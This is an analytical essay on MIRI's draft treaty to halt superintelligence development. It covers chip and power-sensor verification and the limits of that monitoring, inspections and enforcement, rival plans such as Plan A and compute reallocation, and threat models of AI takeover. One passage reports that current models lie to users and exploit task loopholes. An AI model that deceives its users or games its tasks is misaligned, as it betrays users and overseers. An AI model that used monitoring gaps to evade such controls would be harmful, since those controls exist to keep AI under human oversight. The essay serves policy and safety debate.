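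*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work on its own. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could use these with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The other three are features of the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they do not think states could rely on these three layers without substantial further research. They also studied only the use of thousands of chips over several months, while the draft agreement would apply even to a cluster of seventeen.

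Sensor research has advanced since then. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, usually within about three seconds.

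The result is impressive for a device that needs no access to the software, but the test was small. The AI model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, and ran on one chip. The method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

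*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic with equipment outside the chips. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how the cluster was used, which they would still have to check against the operator's declaration.

Monitoring functions inside chips are further from ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions able to withstand covert interference by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be developed in months. Writing in late 2025, they knew of no significant progress and thought the work would still take the full two to five years. Baker and colleagues say the field still needs pilot programmes, among other things.

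AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would be enough, because inspectors who could question staff and examine equipment would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a large company's data centre with hundreds of employees, but less so for military and intelligence facilities. There, Article VII allows foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated methods, which are less mature.

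The draft agreement does not depend on any of these methods working, because owners must switch off any chips whose use the agency cannot establish. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring declared chips a solvable problem for this reason. However, many harmless services could be shut down if the technology is immature. The rule is also politically weak, because the United States or China could apparently veto a finding that its own chips must be switched off.

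### When running a model is itself dangerous

All of this assumes inspectors mainly need to detect training. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. That made verification easier, because detecting the training of a new model is much simpler than detecting whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

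The assumption no longer looks safe. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Success on short tasks does not show how much research has sped up overall. But agents that complete nearly half of such tasks are contributing to AI development, even though running them takes only inference.

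Scher and colleagues warned that if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. They therefore wanted a halt before such models existed. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects that AI systems will already be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

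An electrical current sensor like Kimpson's can show that a chip is running a model, but not whether the model is helping a chemist or designing a better training algorithm. To find that out, inspectors or their software would have to examine what people ask the model and what it produces. Scher lists this as a possible measure, along with restricting chips to approved models and preventing the spread of models that can do AI research. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive that scanning is.

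Scher thinks monitoring AI systems would meet fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. This is true for agents working alone inside a laboratory, but monitoring a public chatbot would require an international agency to screen private conversations, a much larger intrusion than the draft proposed in 2025. Monitoring would also miss small models on home computers, which Scher considers much harder to detect than human researchers.

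The draft agreement therefore needs a new part before anyone could adopt it in late 2026, most obviously a rule on which existing models people may keep running and on what chips. A strict rule would take away some of the most useful systems now in use, which would make the draft less appealing.

### Inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers

Routine monitoring covers only declared sites. Article X provides challenge inspections for suspected secret ones. Any member can request an inspection based on credible information. If the Executive Council approves, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, and each has a say in who inspects it.

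The council's consensus rule applies here too, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. These two countries have the most chips and the most reason to suspect each other. Article X is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which, as Scher notes, members have no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Yet no member has ever requested one, so a similar right may be of little use under Article X, where either country could veto the inspection.

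MIRI's April 2026 post on distributed training suggests that the United States and China could also carry out random inspections, which Article X doesn't provide for. Random visits would deter cheating better than visits that the suspect can veto, so an amendment would be worthwhile.

If one side vetoed an inspection, the other would still have other sources of information. Under Article X, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort through their intelligence agencies, and the Coalition Technical Body would have to give both of them everything it learned, unfiltered. Members also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, a promise that American and Soviet negotiators first made in the arms treaties of the 1970s. If American analysts suspected a site and China vetoed an inspection, the veto would itself be evidence of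 a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. Article X has no such rule, so each government would decide for itself what a veto meant and whether to respond with sanctions or something stronger.

Intelligence agencies would also depend on insiders. Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancels confidentiality contracts that would stop them from reporting, and has members offer asylum to them and their families. It does not offer money, partly because governments might see that as paying their citizens to defect. Scher is more favourable to payment and cites an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

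Insiders are most useful for exposing large projects, which need many builders, technicians and researchers. Baker and colleagues caution that how well this works would depend on how many people knew about a project and how loyal they were. A government could staff a secret site with people it trusted, but it could not be certain that all of them would stay silent, and it would put the whole agreement at risk if one of them talked.

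## Is the halt justified, and could it hold politically?

### The argument for stopping

The case for a halt starts with how developers make AI models. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than hand-written rules, so developers can neither set its goals directly nor read them off its parameters. Scher and colleagues point out that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent both. A superintelligence trained the same way might have goals incompatible with human survival and the ability to pursue them. It could kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of doing something else.

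Scher and colleagues argue that a halt is justified even if this outcome is uncertain. They cite a 2023 survey at top AI conferences in which a minority of respondents, 38 percent, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance is unacceptable, because governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

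Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so Scher and colleagues would stop early. They fear that AI able to do AI research could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. The halt would have to cover everyone, since one developer's mistake could kill people everywhere. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrict other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

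### If the risk is lower, or alignment easier

Even if the risk is 10 percent, how long a halt should last depends on how quickly the risk falls during the halt and what people lose in the meantime. Joe Carlsmith (2026) examines this trade-off in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously.

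Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying at 0.75 percent a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay must cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight we give future generations.

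Over thirty years, those rates add up to about a 3 percent chance of some other existential catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of death for the average person. If a thirty-year halt eliminated a 10 percent risk of extinction, it would be worth the wait for someone who cares mainly about future generations, but not for someone who counts only people alive today. If the initial risk were 1 percent, thirty years would be too long on either view.

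Carlsmith thinks the figures support a delay of at least a few years and possibly much more. He also discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people now alive and finds that they should usually want a slowdown of a few years at most. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they don't say how fast the risk would fall.

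The largest disagreement is about who would do the safety research. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of it, because human researchers are few and slow. If that works, a short halt near the frontier could achieve a lot. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI this way an irresponsible gamble. They argue that AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable AI may not be trustworthy. This dispute explains most of the difference between MIRI's draft and rival proposals, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would resolve it.

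### Lost benefits and the American lead

The draft agreement would deny people whatever benefits more capable general models could have brought, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would also hurt industry and financial markets. Scott Alexander, who helped write a rival plan, worries more about these losses. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets", though he thinks AI may justify slowing down.

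Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would keep some advantage at first, because American companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity and could go on running their models. But it could no longer extend its lead, and China would have a veto over when development resumed. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit that a democracy could lose ground to an authoritarian state this way, possibly permanently.

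Whether a government should accept that risk depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. You do better to race if your rival is racing. But if your rival is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for a stronger position afterwards, so you would probably go slowly too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

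The example works only if both governments believe numbers like these. A leader who thought the danger was imaginary would race anyway. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Government power

Governments could abuse a system that centralises computing, inspects training and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting government abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

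The comparison between a halt and an unregulated race is fair, but a halt has other alternatives. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about domestic regulators, which can approve or refuse a product without owning it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. He is more worried about international enforcement, and finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms "extremely scary".

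He worries most about a single project or country controlling all advanced AI. The draft agreement avoids this during the halt, because nobody would be building such AI. The problem could return afterwards, since one of MIRI's possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a globally monitored development project.

### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest further conditions for ending the halt: an alignment field with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. The charge that MIRI has no exit plan is therefore too strong, but the conditions include no numbers or tests. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, and since the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could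 prolong the halt indefinitely.

Carlsmith objects to plans that focus on stopping AI development and put off deciding how further development would be approved. To judge whether a new American model was safe, an international body would need the developer's most valuable secrets, and some of the body's staff might be Chinese. A domestic regulator can be neutral between competing companies, but no comparable body exists between the American and Chinese governments. The United States would have to either share its methods or accept that nobody could approve the next step.

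According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the halt to raise human intelligence so that smarter people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade by biological means. He doubts that a halt could last that long, because algorithms would keep improving in places inspectors could not see. But he thinks a large coalition could sustain a halt for at least a few years, and perhaps longer, by controlling chips.

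### Chips left in place

A halt that keeps data centres running leaves in place the computing capacity needed to break it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to a rival plan that pauses software progress while the supply of chips keeps growing. Under that plan, computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI-driven research about five times as fast, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

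If the agreement collapsed and a faster race followed, the added harm would depend on how dangerous superintelligence was without an agreement. Forethought notes that if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster race makes things little worse. But if the risk was 10 percent, a failed pause could raise it substantially.

The objection applies less strongly to MIRI's draft, because Article VIII restricts new algorithms and the Executive Council could cap chip production. But the council would not have to do so, and existing chips would remain. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a government that expelled inspectors from one data centre with 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two months. Nobody can calculate the breakout time, the time between a country's decision to break the agreement and its success in building superintelligence,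 because nobody knows how much more computation that would take.

Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing models and because a milder agreement seemed easier to adopt. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Keeping the chips looked better in 2025 than it does now that some existing models can help with AI research.

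### Countries that stay outside

MIRI proposes to reward countries that join and put pressure on those that refuse. Members could use the coalition's data centres for approved work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. Limits on chip sales would make it hard for outsiders to replace their chips as they wore out.

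Export controls would probably work against a country with few chips, at least for some years. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept halving the computation needed every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as some newer estimates suggest, the first developer would need one year and the second two. Algorithmic progress would probably slow under a halt, but export controls alone would not hold a determined country back forever.

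### Enforcement and withdrawal

Under Article XI, a suspected member would first have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII goes further. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members may not annex territory or change a government. They must publicly explain what they are attacking and when they will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

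A member could strike without the council's permission. The council would review the strike afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Combined with the promise not to retaliate, this would give the two leading members wide freedom to use force and leave smaller members with very little protection from it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, and either might retaliate for an attack on its data centres despite a written promise not to. Carlsmith warns that heavier reliance on force raises the risk of a great-power war, which could itself threaten humanity's future.

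An uncontrolled race could also lead to war. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. An agreement with good verification could reduce that fear. The agreement would be most dangerous if verification failed, because each side would then have a legal argument for striking first.

Under Article XV, a country can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender or permanently disable all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, other countries can still attack its AI projects under Article XII. These terms are much harsher than those in the treaties Scher and colleagues cite as models, and it is hard to see who would make the United States or China obey them.

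After North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for punishing a country that has withdrawn, but they admit that the punishment did not stop the weapons programme. The world has lived with a nuclear North Korea for twenty years, but on MIRI's account of superintelligence, one such failure could lead to human extinction.

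Scher and colleagues mention three stronger safeguards: switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, licences that several countries must renew, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize them. They left these out to keep the draft's deterrents minimal. The draft should probably include at least one of these safeguards, because its withdrawal terms are weak against a major power.

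### Two alternatives

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a more permissive plan than MIRI's in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would track chips and move them into data centres that each side could audit, much as MIRI's draft proposes.

The difference is that both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, as Astral Codex Ten explains, and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Those AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a forum discussion of the plan, countries would also limit growth in robot and computing production to fourfold a year. This would hardly feel like a slowdown, since only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by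 the mid-2030s in the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox note.

Alexander argues against waiting longer mainly because agreements collapse. The last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026, and he says the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

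Plan A relies on even more drastic enforcement than MIRI's draft. It would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's after a violation. Forethought doubts that either would do so, since both would lose their data centres and the cheater might already have copied its best models elsewhere. It also worries that Plan A would strengthen China by making algorithms public and letting China nearly catch up in computing power. MIRI's draft would help China less in these ways.

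Larsen and Dean (2026) followed in November with a smaller proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would log how they use their chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Companies would then limit research that makes AI more capable to a fixed share of their computing power and use the rest to serve customers or study safety. In the paper's illustrative company, such research uses 64 percent of computing power. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

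| Proposal | Main limits | What could continue | Delay claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training computation, chips and research | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| Plan A | AI capabilities, with chips under joint monitoring | Gradual progress to top human level | About ten years |
| Compute reallocation | Share of computing power spent on improving AI | Slower frontier research, customer services, safety work | About one year |

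Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put in place either Plan A or MIRI's agreement, which they call Plan S. One advantage of their proposal is that companies could start without a treaty. Its weakness is the boundary between safety and capabilities research, which they admit is hard to define.

### The politics of late 2026

In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues describe one possible staged path to adopting the draft agreement. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and research on verification. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. They would not negotiate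 the caps until the third stage, when they would also test ways to check chip use. The full agreement comes fourth, followed by work on the problems of superintelligence and, eventually, its safe creation.

American politics has moved towards the first of these stages. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not call for a halt. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow frontier development, and that other major developers backed him.

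Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The part closest to MIRI's proposal would make international agreements against superintelligence official American policy.

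The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than MIRI does. Its definition includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably cover models already in use. MIRI's limits on computation are a cruder measure of danger, but a company can tell in advance whether it would break them.

Sanders's bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Appendix C would build on a 2024 agreement between the two governments restricting AI control over nuclear weapons. That agreement is a useful precedent for talks, but it does not limit AI training.

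The staged path also conflicts with the argument for stopping early. Arms control usually advances in small steps, so the stages are realistic, but companies could train models of any size throughout the first two stages. Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait. If Barnett is right, governments would have to test verification and negotiate the caps while building trust, or adopt a temporary slowdown like Larsen and Dean's during the talks.
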